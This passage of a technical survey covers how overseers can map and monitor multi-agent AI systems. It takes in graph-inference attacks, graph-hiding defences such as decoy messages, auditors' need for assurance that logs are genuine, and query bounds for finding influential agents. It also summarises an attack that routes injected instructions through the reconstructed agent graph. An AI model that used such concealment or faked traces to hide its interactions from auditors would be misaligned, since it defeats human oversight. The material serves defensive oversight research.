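*WebWeaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer controls one ordinary agent, knows which agents take part, and can collect messages from comparable systems to train on. This is roughly the position of a firm that contributes one agent to a joint project. When the neighbouring agents could be induced to reveal their message histories, F1 for links was between 0.87 and 1.00. Every link the method reported was real, but it missed 23% of the links on one of the four datasets. When the observer used only messages that its own agent received during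 normal work, F1 was between 0.79 and 0.82. On a team with twelve links, that would mean missing about three and reporting two that don't exist.

The tests covered systems of 5 to 20 agents running on small open models and did not include a live platform. The method also ignores the direction of interactions, so it cannot distinguish a search agent whose output all the other agents read from a report writer that reads all the other agents' output.

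An overseer with logs could still use such methods to search for unplanned channels. Agents that read each other tend to produce related text, so unexplained similarity between the outputs of two agents with no recorded link would be worth investigating. This search would raise many false alarms, since agents that share a model and a task write similar things anyway.

### Concealment and outside auditors

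Developers have reason to hide the graph, since it may have taken a lot of work to design and an attacker could use it to choose which agents to target. Liang and colleagues tried two existing attacks, which worked on single agents in up to 76.7% of attempts but never on three multi-agent frameworks. Their own attack, which used the reconstructed graph to choose its route, succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts. It also packaged its instructions differently, so the graph explains only part of the improvement.

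MIRAGE, a system proposed by He, Wen and colleagues, works on the real graph but shows outsiders text that fits a false graph with the same agents and different links. In teams built with one of the frameworks, an attack that tries to infer the links had an F1 of 0.39 to 0.52 under MIRAGE, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 under two simpler defences. On the general-knowledge questions, its F1 was 0.49. An attacker who knew the order in which the agents spoke and claimed every link that order allows would have scored about 0.60, so the inferred graph was nearly useless as a list of links.

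MIRAGE fails if an attacker gets hold of the genuine messages. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this has happened and hides the real links among decoys by having agents send each other extra messages that look useful but hardly change the recipient's answer. This lowered the best attack's F1 for links from over 0.87 to 0.62, and the overall similarity between the inferred and real graphs from over 0.94 to 0.71. In 16 of 18 settings, statistical tests ruled out a loss of more than five percentage points in task accuracy. The defence remains untested on graphs that change at run time.

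Decoys may also spread errors. The sender bases a decoy message on its real output and the recipient reads it, so the decoy is a real link in the interaction graph. Cheung and colleagues checked that decoys don't change normal answers, but that doesn't show whether a sender's mistakes can spread through them. If a decoy from A1 to B1 passed on errors as easily as an ordinary link, it would raise A1's influence from 2.88 to 4.05, as the shared file did.

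Concealing the graph also hinders an auditor who tests the system from outside. A false graph may be worse for the auditor than no graph, since it is meant to look plausible and would lead the auditor to watch the wrong agents with some confidence. The effect depends on the graph's structure. In a team with one obvious coordinator, hiding the links changes little because attackers and auditors can both guess which agent is most influential. In an irregular graph, hiding the links protects influential agents well from attackers but makes them just as hard for an auditor to find.

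The conflict is smaller if the operator cooperates, because both methods leave the operator with a record of the real links. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but kept the right to redact non-public information from what the researchers published. A similar arrangement could let an auditor see the graph without making it public. The auditor would still need some assurance that the logs are real, since software that produces convincing false traces for attackers could also produce them for auditors. The auditor could plant a harmless, distinctive error at one agent and see where it turns up. If the error reaches an agent to which the disclosed graph shows no path, the graph is missing a link.

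## How many probes does the search need in the worst case?

An overseer without a full map of the system can learn about it one probe at a time. A worst-case bound is a number of probes that is enough on any graph, including graphs built to defeat the search. Eckles and colleagues prove such bounds for edge queries and for spread queries. For a system of a thousand agents, either method would take more work than reading every connection or testing every agent hundreds of times. But on a real social network, about 200 spread queries worked as well as knowing the full network. The spread-query method also assumes that errors cross each connection equally easily in both directions, which is often false in agent systems.

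### Buying one connection at a time

An overseer can simulate a cascade using only the lines that the error crosses. The edge-query algorithm of Eckles and colleagues uses this to save queries. It draws some starting agents at random. For each line at a starting agent, it tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the chance that an error crosses the line, and makes an edge query only on heads. It does the same for each newly found agent until no new ones turn up or the group has passed a set size. This gives one possible pattern of live lines, and the algorithm repeats the process with fresh coin tosses to get many such patterns.

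An agent's score is the number of starting agents in its group, summed over all copies. If its group contains three starting agents in one copy, two in another and one in a third, it scores six. The algorithm picks the agent with the highest score, sets the value of that agent's groups to zero so that later picks don't count them again, and repeats until it has picked $k$ agents. This imitates greedy choice on the sampled copies.

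The expected influence of the chosen set is at least $(1-1/e)L-\epsilon n$, where $L$ is the largest influence any $k$ agents can have, $n$ is the number of agents and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the overseer sets. Up to logarithms and factors that depend on $\epsilon$, the number of edge queries grows as $pn^2+\sqrt{p}\,n^{1.5}$. A graph of $n$ agents has at most about $n^2/2$ edges, so the method saves queries only when $p$ is small.

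Sampling probably saves nothing for agent teams. Each copy uses about a share $p$ of the lines, so growing roughly $1/p$ copies takes as much reading as the whole graph. With 1,000 agents and $k=1$, the formulas call for about 15,300 copies grown from every agent, which gives only a 90% chance of a result that may still fall short by about a third of all agents. Sampling would then take less reading than the whole graph only if errors crossed a line less than once in 15,000 tries. Xie and colleagues fitted rates between 0.37 and 0.92 to their codeword tests, so an overseer with access to the logs should read the whole graph.

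### A ring of cliques

No algorithm can avoid the $n^2$ on every graph. Eckles and colleagues prove this with cliques, groups in which every agent exchanges messages with every other. Suppose that 3,600 agents form 36 cliques of 100, that errors cross every connection, and that six cliques chosen at random are joined into a ring. Each of the six loses one internal connection, and the two agents it linked connect instead to agents in the neighbouring cliques, so every agent keeps the same number of connections. An error that starts in the ring reaches 600 agents, and an error that starts elsewhere reaches 100. The average influence across all agents is 183.

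To do better than a random draw, the overseer has to find an altered line, and altered lines look no different from the others before they are queried. Each line has a 1 in 29,700 chance of being altered, so $q$ edge queries find an altered line with probability at most $q/29{,}700$. To reach an average influence of 300, half the maximum, the overseer therefore needs at least 5,800 queries. With ten times as many agents, still divided into 36 cliques, each clique has about a hundred times as many lines, and the overseer needs at least 580,000 queries. A similar construction works for any fixed fraction of the maximum.

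Allowing a small loss $\epsilon n$ doesn't help here, because the ring holds a fixed share of all agents. The example depends on errors crossing lines easily. It can be adjusted to smaller fixed values of $p$, but it fails if $p$ shrinks as the system grows.

The number of probes also depends on what each probe returns. Suppose one probe lets the overseer read an agent's whole log, which shows all of its connections. Twelve of the 3,600 agents have a connection that leaves their clique, so by the same argument the overseer needs at least 58 readings, and about 580 in the larger system. The number now grows with $n$ instead of $n^2$, so an overseer who can read whole logs needs far fewer probes than one who can only ask about single connections.

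### Starting cascades at random

For spread queries, Eckles and colleagues use a simpler algorithm that needs no map. In each of $k$ rounds, the overseer starts cascades at randomly drawn agents and records which agents adopt the error. The overseer discards every cascade that includes an agent chosen in an earlier round, then picks the agent that appears in the most remaining cascades.

It may seem odd to look for good spreaders by counting who receives errors. It works because, when errors cross lines equally easily both ways, a chain of live lines from one agent to another can be followed in either direction. The chance that agent $u$ appears in a cascade from a random agent is therefore

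$$\Pr[u\text{ appears}]=\frac{\Gamma(u)}{n}.$$

In the team of thirteen, this is $4.75/13\approx0.37$ for P, 0.33 for a lead and 0.22 for a worker.

Each cascade also gives information about all the agents. After about 620 random starts, P's count of appearances is expected to exceed a given lead's by twice the standard error of the difference. Averaging cascade sizes separately for each of the thirteen agents would reach the same precision after about 2,400 runs.

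The guarantee is again $(1-1/e)L-\epsilon n$, and the number of spread queries is at most

$$\frac{81k^2\ln(6nk/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^3}.$$

For $k=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $n=1{,}000$, the bound is about 890,000 queries, or 890 per agent. It grows very slowly with $n$, which appears only inside the logarithm, but it exceeds $n$ until the system has about 1.5 million agents. Searching for two of the 1,000 agents instead of one raises the bound to about 3.8 million queries, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by more than eight.

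Even for the team of thirteen, the bound is about 540,000 queries, although 620 already separate P from a lead fairly well. Much of this gap comes from the proof, which divides the tolerance $\epsilon$ into three parts. Because $\epsilon$ is cubed in the bound, this alone multiplies the bound by 27. A better proof might lower it considerably. Eckles and colleagues show that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to $k$, and they suspect that the true requirement is closer to $k^2$.

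### The hidden clique

No algorithm can avoid the loss of $\epsilon n$ with few spread queries. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 agents form a clique, errors always spread inside it, and the other 9,990 agents exchange no messages. Each agent in the clique has an influence of 10, the maximum. An overseer who tests 100 agents has about a 10% chance of hitting the clique. Otherwise the overseer learns only that those 100 don't spread errors and has to guess among the rest. Across both cases, the chosen agent's average influence is about 1.9, or 19% of the maximum.

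The overseer would have to test about 6% of all agents to get half the maximum on average, however large the system is. Eckles and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum on every graph if the number of spread queries grows more slowly than $n$.

An overseer can often accept this loss, because the guarantee is useful when some error can reach a large part of the system, and those are usually the errors an overseer fears most. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 10,000 agents, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 1,000 adopters, so it is useless on a graph where the worst error reaches only ten.

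The exception is a small group that can do great harm, such as ten agents with access to payments. If the overseer knows which agents these are, it helps to start more of the cascades from them. An agent's chance of appearing in a cascade then measures its influence with the dangerous agents weighted more heavily, and the allowed loss becomes a share of the total weight. If the overseer doesn't know which agents can make payments, the search still won't find the hidden clique.

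### Two hundred queries on a real network

Eckles and colleagues also tested the algorithm on the Facebook network of the University of Pennsylvania, with 41,536 people who had about 66 friends each. A behaviour crossed each friendship with probability 0.01. With about 200 spread queries, the algorithm chose seeds that spread the behaviour as far as those chosen by a greedy algorithm that knew the whole network. For four seeds and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 21 million queries.

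The two numbers don't conflict, because the bound covers every possible graph and the simulation covers only one. In the simulated network, a few very well-connected people probably turn up in many cascades, and several choices are probably about equally good. Neither is true of the hidden clique. The simulation is encouraging evidence for large systems with obvious hubs, but an overseer can't use it to determine whether a particular system is one of them.

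Searching also brings diminishing returns. Eckles and colleagues assumed a cost of 10 per seed and 1 per query, and a revenue of 0.1 per adopter, and found that profit was highest with four seeds and only 44 queries. They also found that information was worth less when there were more seeds. They cite work by Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi on large random networks, where slightly more than $k$ seeds chosen at random can beat the best possible $k$. Watching a few more agents may therefore help an overseer as much as searching for longer.

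Two conditions made the simulation easier than a test on agents. Facebook friendships run both ways, and the test cascades spread exactly as easily as the cascades whose size mattered. A planted error may cross lines more or less easily than a real one, and Eckles and colleagues leave open how such a mismatch affects the results. In the team of thirteen, a planted error that rarely crossed lines would point to a lead, even if real errors crossed them often enough to make P more influential. That mistake does little harm in this team but could do more in others.

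### When errors travel one way

Suppose the thirteen agents only report upwards, with workers writing to their leads and leads writing to P. P still appears in a random cascade with probability 0.37, more often than any other agent, so the algorithm picks P. But P is only the agent most exposed to other agents' errors, and its own errors reach no other agent.

The same failure occurs with two-way lines if trust is one-sided. In the last three rows of the table, the assumed probability that an error crosses a line is 0.5 going down and 0.05 going up.

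| How errors travel | Agent | Chance of appearing in a random cascade | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally both ways | P | 0.37 | 4.75 |
| | A lead | 0.33 | 4.25 |
| | A worker | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Upwards only | P | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| | A lead | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| | A worker | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| Mostly downwards | P | 0.09 | 4.75 |
| | A lead | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| | A worker | 0.14 | 1.11 |

In both asymmetric cases, counting appearances ranks the agents in exactly the wrong order. This matters in practice because Xie and colleagues' star-shaped teams had the same kind of asymmetry.

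Eckles and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix on directed graphs, and show that no other way of using spread queries solves it with only a few. Their example is a star in which the centre writes to all the outer agents and reads none of them. A cascade from an outer agent reveals only that agent, so the overseer can find the centre only by starting a cascade there, which takes on the order of $n$ queries. A search agent whose notes everyone reads would be just as hard to find this way.

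Order $n$ probes are manageable for a small team. The overseer can start cascades at each of the thirteen agents in turn and compare their average sizes, which works whatever the direction of the lines. Needing that many probes becomes an obstacle with thousands of agents, where random starts were supposed to keep the number of probes small.

### Tracing errors backwards

The direction problem disappears if the overseer can run cascades in reverse. *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (2012) uses backward searches to find influential nodes in a known graph. Each search starts at a random agent and finds the agents whose errors would have reached it. It tosses a coin for every line that leads into the agent, moves to the sources whose lines are live, and repeats the process from them. The agents it visits form a reverse reachable set. Seddighin (2026) explains in *Maximizing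 Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* that the influence of any set $S$ is $n$ times the probability that a random reverse reachable set contains at least one member of $S$.

In the team that only reports upwards, a backward search from P can visit leads and workers, while one from a worker stops immediately. A worker now appears in a backward search with probability $1.75/13\approx0.13$, a lead with probability 0.12 and P with probability 0.08, which is the correct order. If it uses reverse cascades, the algorithm of Eckles and colleagues keeps its guarantee and its bound of $81k^2\ln(6nk/\epsilon)/\epsilon^3$ on directed graphs too.

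Eckles and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone would run a cascade in reverse among people. This is easier among AI agents, as long as the software saves each agent's input. The overseer can pick an agent, look up whose output it read, and repeat the step for those sources, without running the system again. If every other agent reads a search agent's notes and usually believes them, the search agent would appear in nearly every trace.

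The overseer can recover the direction of each line from the logs, but not its strength. For example, the logs show that A read a message from A1, but not how likely A was to believe an error in it. The overseer has to assume that probability or measure it, for example by placing an error in that one message and rerunning only A. Rerunning one agent's turn takes much less computation than running the whole team, though a reverse search may need many such reruns. In the team with one-sided trust, assuming a probability of 0.5 everywhere would put a worker's influence at 2.88, when the true value is 1.11.

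Backward searches need especially few edge queries under the linear threshold model, because each agent has at most one decisive source. Every search therefore follows a single path and uses at most $n$ queries.

### When lines succeed and fail together

Backward searches that decide at random, separately for each line, whether it is live can also pick the wrong node as the most influential. Sadeh, Cohen and Kaplan (2019), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Influence Maximization*, show this with a graph in which either all the red lines are live or all the blue ones are, each with probability one half. A search that treats the lines as independent picks the wrong node here because it counts paths that mix red and blue lines, which are never live at the same time.

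Agent systems can easily have such dependence, because a plausible error may convince every reader and an implausible one may convince none. Suppose that in the team of thirteen, half of all errors cross every line and the other half cross none. Each line still carries an error half the time, but every agent now has an influence of 7, since half the errors reach all thirteen agents and the rest stay at the seed. An overseer who assumed a separate coin flip for each line would calculate 4.75 for P and 2.88 for a worker, and would rank P higher even though their influence is equal.

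A backward search through one complete run avoids this error because it uses lines that were all active in the same run. The overseer would need to plant errors and record which messages carried them, and Sadeh and colleagues note that each run generally provides only one independent search. Searches assembled from many runs take less work but require the lines to be independent.

Sadeh and colleagues also improved the best-known bound for averaging over complete simulations. If cascades last at most $\tau$ steps and the overseer wants $s$ agents, the number of simulations grows as

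$$\frac{s\,\tau\,\ln(n/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The earlier bound had $n$ in place of $\tau$. For 1,000 agents and five steps the new bound is 200 times smaller, if the unstated constants are similar. The improvement is surprising because estimating one agent's influence accurately can still take on the order of $n$ simulations, for example when its errors almost always die out but occasionally reach everyone. Finding an agent close to the best turns out to be easier than measuring every agent. The result covers independent cascade and linear threshold, along with some models in which small groups of lines depend on each other.

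Eckles and colleagues cite this as a much better bound, but it counts simulations, while theirs counts spread queries. A simulation fixes the outcome of every line, so it shows how far an error would spread from any starting agent, while a spread query shows only the cascade from one agent. An overseer could get closer to a full simulation by planting a different harmless marker at each agent in the same run and following all of them. This would measure every agent's reach at once and work with one-way lines. However, the markers could affect each other, and agents may treat a marker differently from a mistake.

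### Faster algorithms and the price of a trace

Two papers from September 2026 speed up the search for influential nodes in a known graph, but they don't reduce the number of probes needed to discover an unknown one. Older methods based on reverse reachable sets took time proportional to $(n+m)k$, where $m$ is the number of lines, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on $\epsilon$. Seddighin removed the factor $k$, and so did *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (2026), developed with help from GPT-6 Astra. An overseer who already has the graph can therefore analyse a very large system quickly.

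One of Seddighin's negative results does bear on backward tracing, because it measures the work of each search by the number of agents visited. When independent random searches keep finding the same large group, each repeat search takes a lot of work and adds nothing new, so the overseer reaches the work limit before seeing most of the smaller groups. For the more general problem of choosing $k$ items that cover as many sets as possible, Seddighin proves that no algorithm limited to such samples, with total work proportional to $n$, can guarantee more than a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the maximum. For $k=100$, that fraction is about a tenth, up to a constant factor.

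This exact lower bound does not carry over to influence in graphs. Seddighin proves a weaker one there, of order $k^{-1/4}$, and only for the standard greedy algorithm on a reduced budget. Seddighin's remedy is still useful. After choosing some agents, the algorithm draws new samples only from the cases those agents miss, and it limits how far each search may go. An overseer can copy the idea by abandoning a backward trace as soon as it reaches an agent already on the watch list, since that trace would not be counted anyway.

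### Learning from past incidents

Without probes, even a very large collection of past incident reports can be useless for choosing which agents to watch. Suppose each report lists the agents where errors started and the number of agents that ended up wrong. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) prove that, in the worst case, the best achievable fraction of the maximum spread shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. This holds for any number of reports that grows as a fixed power of $n$, drawn from any distribution.

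The proof hides one good group of $k$ agents among several bad groups of the same size. Together, the good agents reach far more agents than any bad group does. But when only a few agents from each group start with an error, good and bad groups give the same counts of agents reached. When many agents start with an error, the sample includes enough agents of a third kind, called masking agents, to reach everyone by themselves. Nearly all samples fall into one of these two cases, so the overseer can't tell from the counts which group to watch, even if it works out how the agents are grouped.

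The overseer could still use the same reports to predict the size of most future incidents quite accurately, but the predictions fail for the rare set of seeds that matters. Balkanski, Immorlica and Singer (2017) draw the same conclusion in *The Importance of Communities for Learning to Influence* for influence in social networks when the data consist of seed sets and cascade sizes.

An overseer who can choose the seeds avoids the problem by testing each suspected group separately. In general, greedy choice with freely chosen tests reaches the usual 63%. The spread queries of Eckles and colleagues also avoid the problem, because they record which agents adopted the error as well as how many. Two cascades of five agents have the same count, but the names show which agents the cascades have in common.

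Reports that name the agents reached are not always enough. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2020) estimates an agent's reach by taking all the samples in which it was a seed, or starting point, and keeping only the agents reached in every one. Suppose the thirteen agents report upwards and errors always pass. An incident that starts at A1 and B2 reaches A1, A, B2, B and P. Another that starts at A1 and C3 reaches A1, A, C3, C and P. Both incidents reach A1, A and P, which is exactly A1's reach.

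Chen and colleagues prove that an efficient version of this method gets about 32% of the maximum if no sample has more than $k$ seeds, every agent is a seed reasonably often, and seeds do not tend to occur together. If any one of these conditions fails, no fixed fraction can be guaranteed in general. Real incidents are likely to break at least two of them, because some agents rarely err and agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The method also assumes that an agent's errors reach the same agents every time. If lines carry errors only half the time, the overlap shrinks with each new incident until only A1 is left.

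Incident reports should therefore name the agents where the error started and those that adopted it. Even with such reports, some tests that start from randomly chosen agents are worth running, because they cover agents that have not yet made a mistake.

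## When do communities and other regularities make the search cheaper?

The graphs on which a search with few probes fails are artificial, such as a ring hidden among identical cliques. Real networks are more regular. Their members often form communities, which exchange many messages internally and few with outsiders, and a few members often have far more contacts than the others. Communities reduce the number of probes needed if errors mostly stay inside them, because the overseer then needs only one well-placed agent from each large community. Well-connected agents help even without communities, since an overseer can find them by asking random agents whom they read. On Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment, agents often interact outside their communities, but attention is highly concentrated on a few agents.

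### Finding groups in a graph

The stochastic block model is the standard model of a graph with communities. It divides the agents into groups and links each pair at random, with one probability for pairs in the same group and a lower one for pairs in different groups. Community detection tries to recover the groups from the links.

One approach is to look for the grouping with the highest modularity. This is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if the links were redrawn at random while every agent kept its number of contacts:

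$$Q=\sum_{c}\left[\frac{m_c}{m}-\left(\frac{D_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of links in the graph, $m_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $D_c$ is the sum of its members' contact counts. In the team of thirteen, each lead and its three workers are joined by 3 of the 12 links and have 7 of the 24 link ends. $Q$ is 0.479 when these three teams are the groups and P is on its own, and it rises to 0.490 when P joins any one of them. A program that maximises modularity would therefore assign P to an arbitrary team, and the resulting groups would not show that P connects all three.

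A high modularity score also doesn't prove that communities exist. A chain of thirteen agents has no communities, but cutting it into four pieces gives a modularity of 0.497. The score is informative only when compared with the scores of random graphs that keep each agent's number of contacts.

Spectral methods also use the eigenvectors after the principal one. The principal eigenvector gives every agent a positive score, but the next ones separate the teams. One of them gives $\sqrt3$ to A, $1$ to each of A's workers, $-\sqrt3$ to B, $-1$ to each of B's workers, and zero to every other agent. Another separates C's team from the other two. Both give zero to P, which belongs to no team.

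### When groups leave no usable trace

Even the best method fails if the groups are too faint. Suppose a large system has $n$ agents in two equal groups, and any two agents are linked with probability $a/n$ inside a group and $b/n$ across groups. Mathematicians have proved that the links reveal the groups better than guessing only if

$$(a-b)^2>2(a+b).$$

With $a=8$ and $b=2$, an agent has on average four contacts in its own group and one in the other. The left side is 36 and the right side is 20, so the groups are detectable. With $a=6$ and $b=4$, an agent still has five contacts on average, but three are in its own group and two are in the other. The left side falls to 4 while the right side stays at 20, so no method can recover the groups, however much computing power it uses.

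The condition comes from a race between two effects. Each step away from an agent multiplies the number of agents in view by $(a+b)/2$, and each of them is a clue to the first agent's group. But each step also weakens every clue by a factor of $(a-b)/(a+b)$. Averaging many clues makes up for the weakening if

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\left(\frac{a-b}{a+b}\right)^2>1,$$

which is the same inequality rearranged. For the two examples the left side is 1.8 and 0.2.

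The threshold applies to large sparse graphs in which all links are visible. If an overseer sees only a random share $f$ of the links, $a$ and $b$ shrink to $fa$ and $fb$. In the detectable example, the groups become undetectable once $f$ falls below 56%, so an overseer who has probed half of the links does no better than guessing. With the same three-to-two split as in the undetectable example, detection becomes possible once agents have more than 25 contacts each. An overseer who can read the team assignments in the system's configuration doesn't need to infer the groups from the links.

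### Sampling communities without mapping them

An overseer may not need to know which community each agent belongs to. *Maximizing Influence in an Unknown Social Network* (Wilder, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm called ARISEN that chooses agents in different large communities without identifying the communities' boundaries. Each probe reveals all of one agent's connections.

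Suppose 1,000 agents form communities of 500, 300 and 200. Two agents in the same community are linked with probability 0.03, and there are almost no links between communities. An agent then has 15, 9 or 6 contacts on average, depending on its community. ARISEN proceeds in four steps.

1. It picks agents at random, say 20 of them. On average 10 come from the largest community, 6 from the middle one and 4 from the smallest.
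2. From each, it takes a short random walk, moving to a random contact of the current agent at every step. The walk rarely leaves its community. ARISEN averages the number of contacts of the agents it meets, after correcting for the fact that random walks visit well-connected agents more often. An average of 15 contacts implies a community of $15/0.03=500$.
3. It gives each starting agent a weight inversely proportional to the estimated size of its community. The weights here are 0.1, 0.167 and 0.25, so each community has a total weight of 1 even though the largest supplied the most starting agents.
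4. To choose two agents, it sets the weights in the smallest community to zero and draws twice in proportion to the remaining weights.

Each of the two large communities gets at least one of the draws with probability 75%. But the draws are made without knowing which starting agents belong together, so half of the time both land in the same community. With more draws and equally many large communities, each large community's chance of getting at least one draw falls towards $1-1/e$, or 63%.

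A refinement replaces each starting agent with the most influential agent found on its walk. It also gives larger communities more weight when, in simulations, a second seed there reaches more agents than a first seed elsewhere.

When the $k$ largest communities are equal in size and together hold at least 1% of all agents, Wilder and colleagues prove that ARISEN reaches a fraction of about

$$\left(0.62-\frac1k\right)\beta$$

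of the best possible influence, where $\beta$ is the share of a community that a large cascade reaches. The number of probes grows as $\log^6 n$. For a search for a single agent the guarantee is empty, and for ten agents it is about 52% of the maximum at best.

The probe count is also not useful at realistic sizes. For 1,000 agents, $\log^6 n$ is about 109,000 with natural logarithms, and it falls below $n$ only at about 24 million agents. The full formula also multiplies it by a factor that depends on the desired accuracy and is $10^{12}$ at the settings behind the simplified result. The theorem therefore shows how the number of probes grows in very large systems, but it doesn't show whether ARISEN saves probes in a system of 1,000 agents.

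The proof also requires that communities have very few links to one another. On average, a large cascade in one community must carry the error across fewer than one of the links that lead out of it. If each link passes errors on with probability 0.5, a community can have at most two outside links on average, however many agents it contains. The three teams in the example meet this condition because each has one outside link, but few real departments would meet it.

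### How ARISEN did in practice

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Wilder and colleagues simulated cascades on artificial block-model graphs and on networks of homeless young people in Los Angeles, households in Indian villages, and scientists who had published together. The networks had about 150 to 1,500 members. ARISEN read the connections of 20–35% of them and often reached 20–50% more people than the best rival method. Its lead was largest when influence spread with a small but nonzero probability, because almost any choice of seeds works well when spread is easy.

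Two of the competing methods used the same number of probes as ARISEN. One looked up the connections of random people and then chose seeds with a standard algorithm. The other used ARISEN's random walks but seeded the communities with the largest estimates, so it often seeded the same community repeatedly. Both did clearly worse than ARISEN, so both the walks and the weights matter. The remaining methods used fewer probes when there were few seeds, which accounts for some of ARISEN's lead over them.

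Extra seeds can also make up for a simpler way of choosing them. In one comparison, competing methods used a third more seeds than ARISEN. One of them seeded the best-connected friend of each randomly chosen person. The extra seeds narrowed ARISEN's lead to 0.03% in one Indian village, but among homeless youth ARISEN still reached 24% more people.

No one seems to have used ARISEN itself in the field. Wilder (2018) explains in *Thesis Proposal* that random walks are impractical at a shelter because the next person on the walk may not be there that day. A simpler system called CHANGE interviews some randomly chosen people and one random contact of each. In a pilot on HIV prevention, it surveyed 18% of the young people at one centre, and the peer leaders it chose passed information to 70% to 80% of the others. Two algorithms that knew the whole network did about as well at other centres. Choosing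 the people with the most contacts reached only 27%.

Each pilot had only 60–70 participants and took place in a different population, so part of that gap may come from differences between the centres rather than the methods. Still, the result suggests that a fifth of the network can be enough. AI agents also remove the practical obstacle, because their logs are always available and a random walk through them takes seconds.

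### Learning from incidents when groups are separate

Community structure can also help an overseer who has only records of past incidents. The earlier impossibility result concerned reports that list where errors started and how many agents adopted them. Balkanski and colleagues show that such reports are enough when very few links connect the communities, and call their method COPS.

COPS first estimates each agent's contribution, which is how much larger incidents are on average when that agent is among the seeds. It then ranks the agents by contribution and goes down the list, removing any agent whose contribution shrinks too much when a higher-ranked agent is also a seed.

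Suppose the three teams in the example worked without P, and errors always spread to the whole team. An error at A1 would reach four agents. Adding A2 as a second seed would still give four, while adding B1 instead would give eight. The overseer can tell from these counts alone that A1 and A2 are on the same team and B1 is on another. Such comparisons fail on the worst-case graphs, but in a block model an agent's contribution is roughly the size of its community, so the overseer can use the counts to find the large communities.

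Balkanski and colleagues prove that COPS comes arbitrarily close to the best choice as communities grow, provided that there are no links between communities, each community is dense enough for errors to reach all of it, and incidents rarely touch any given community. Under weaker density assumptions, COPS still guarantees a constant fraction of the best choice's spread. They also report good results in experiments.

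COPS misses the best pair in the original team, which includes P, when the passing probability is 0.5. P has the largest contribution, so COPS always keeps it, but the best pair is two leads. Greedy choice makes the same mistake, and the loss is only 10%.

A bigger problem is that COPS can judge the overlap between two agents only from incidents in which both made a mistake. If each errs independently in one run out of a hundred, both err in only one run out of ten thousand. The proof also assumes that seeds occur independently, but agents built on the same model often fail together.

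### When the smaller group is the greater danger

ARISEN seeds the largest communities because an error confined to one community can reach the most agents in a large one. If agents need several sources before they believe an error, a smaller group can matter more. In *Maximizing Influence Propagation in Networks with Community Structure*, Galstyan, Musoyan and Cohen (2009) studied networks in which nodes adopt only after a minimum number of neighbours have.

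In such a network, a cascade dies out unless enough nodes start with the error, and the number required grows with the size of the group. If 5% is enough, a group of 500 needs 25 of these seed nodes, while a population of 5,000 needs 250. Once the error has spread through the small group, it can reach the rest of the population if enough links lead out of the group.

Galstyan and colleagues simulated 5,000 nodes in ten groups of 500. Each node had on average eight contacts inside its group and eight outside, and needed between two and five of them to adopt before it did. They compared choosing the initial adopters, or seeds, greedily from all nodes with choosing them greedily from a single group. With few seeds, neither method set off a large cascade, and with many seeds, both did. With an intermediate number, only choosing from a single group did. This advantage faded in networks with a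 few extremely well-connected nodes, which can start a cascade on their own.

An attacker who plants the same false claim with several members of one small team could therefore do more damage than one who spreads it across the largest departments. Tests that plant a claim with only one agent at a time would not detect this difference.

### Asking a random agent for a contact

A shortcut that takes much less work, and doesn't require communities, is to pick a random agent and then one of its contacts at random. On average, the contact has more connections than the first agent, because an agent with many contacts appears on many agents' contact lists. The same effect among people is called the friendship paradox.

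In the team of thirteen, a contact chosen this way has a 77% chance of being a lead, a 17% chance of being a worker and a 6% chance of being P. Its average influence is 4.04, or 85% of P's. A random agent averages 70% of P's influence, so reading one agent's connections closes half the gap to P. Under the linear threshold model, the same step raises average influence from 57% to 88% of the best agent's.

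When messages travel one way, the overseer has to ask which agents the probed agent reads, since its errors come from them. This makes it easy to find a search agent that everyone reads, which queries spread across the system tend to miss, because it appears in any reader's log.

Evidence from field trials is mixed. *Influence maximization under limited network information* (Ou, Buskens and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in rural Honduras in which health programmes spread further when they started with friends of randomly chosen people than with randomly chosen people. Eckles and colleagues point to other trials with less encouraging results, and note that starting with friends has no guarantee under any model of contagion.

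Ou and colleagues collected one random contact from each of 15% of the nodes and seeded the best-connected of these contacts. They simulated linear threshold cascades on artificial networks and on ten real ones with 100 to 7,600 members. With some exceptions, their method beat random seeding that used twice as many seeds, random-contact seeding that used 50% more seeds, and seeding the best-connected nodes from a random 30% of the network. It worked best where some nodes had far more contacts than others. It presumably works because its seeds are both well connected and scattered.

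Software can also learn which agent to ask next. *Influence maximization in unknown social networks* (Kamarthi and colleagues, 2019) trained a program by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes over many attempts. At each step, the program uses the part of the network found so far to pick a node and reveal its contacts. After the last query, a standard algorithm chooses seeds from the discovered part, and the reward is the number of nodes they reach in the full network. *CLAIM* (Li, Lowalekar and Varakantham, 2021) learned more from each training attempt and reached up to 7.51% more nodes than the earlier program.

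A best-case gain of 7.51% is small compared with the gain from asking for one contact at all. Training also requires complete maps of similar networks. A company that runs hundreds of similar agent teams has such maps, but it can probably also read all of the next team's logs.

### Would a few more random seeds do as well?

Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi found that a few more than $k$ random seeds can beat the best $k$ seeds, so the search may not be worth doing. Random seeds do well because a large cascade needs only one successful start.

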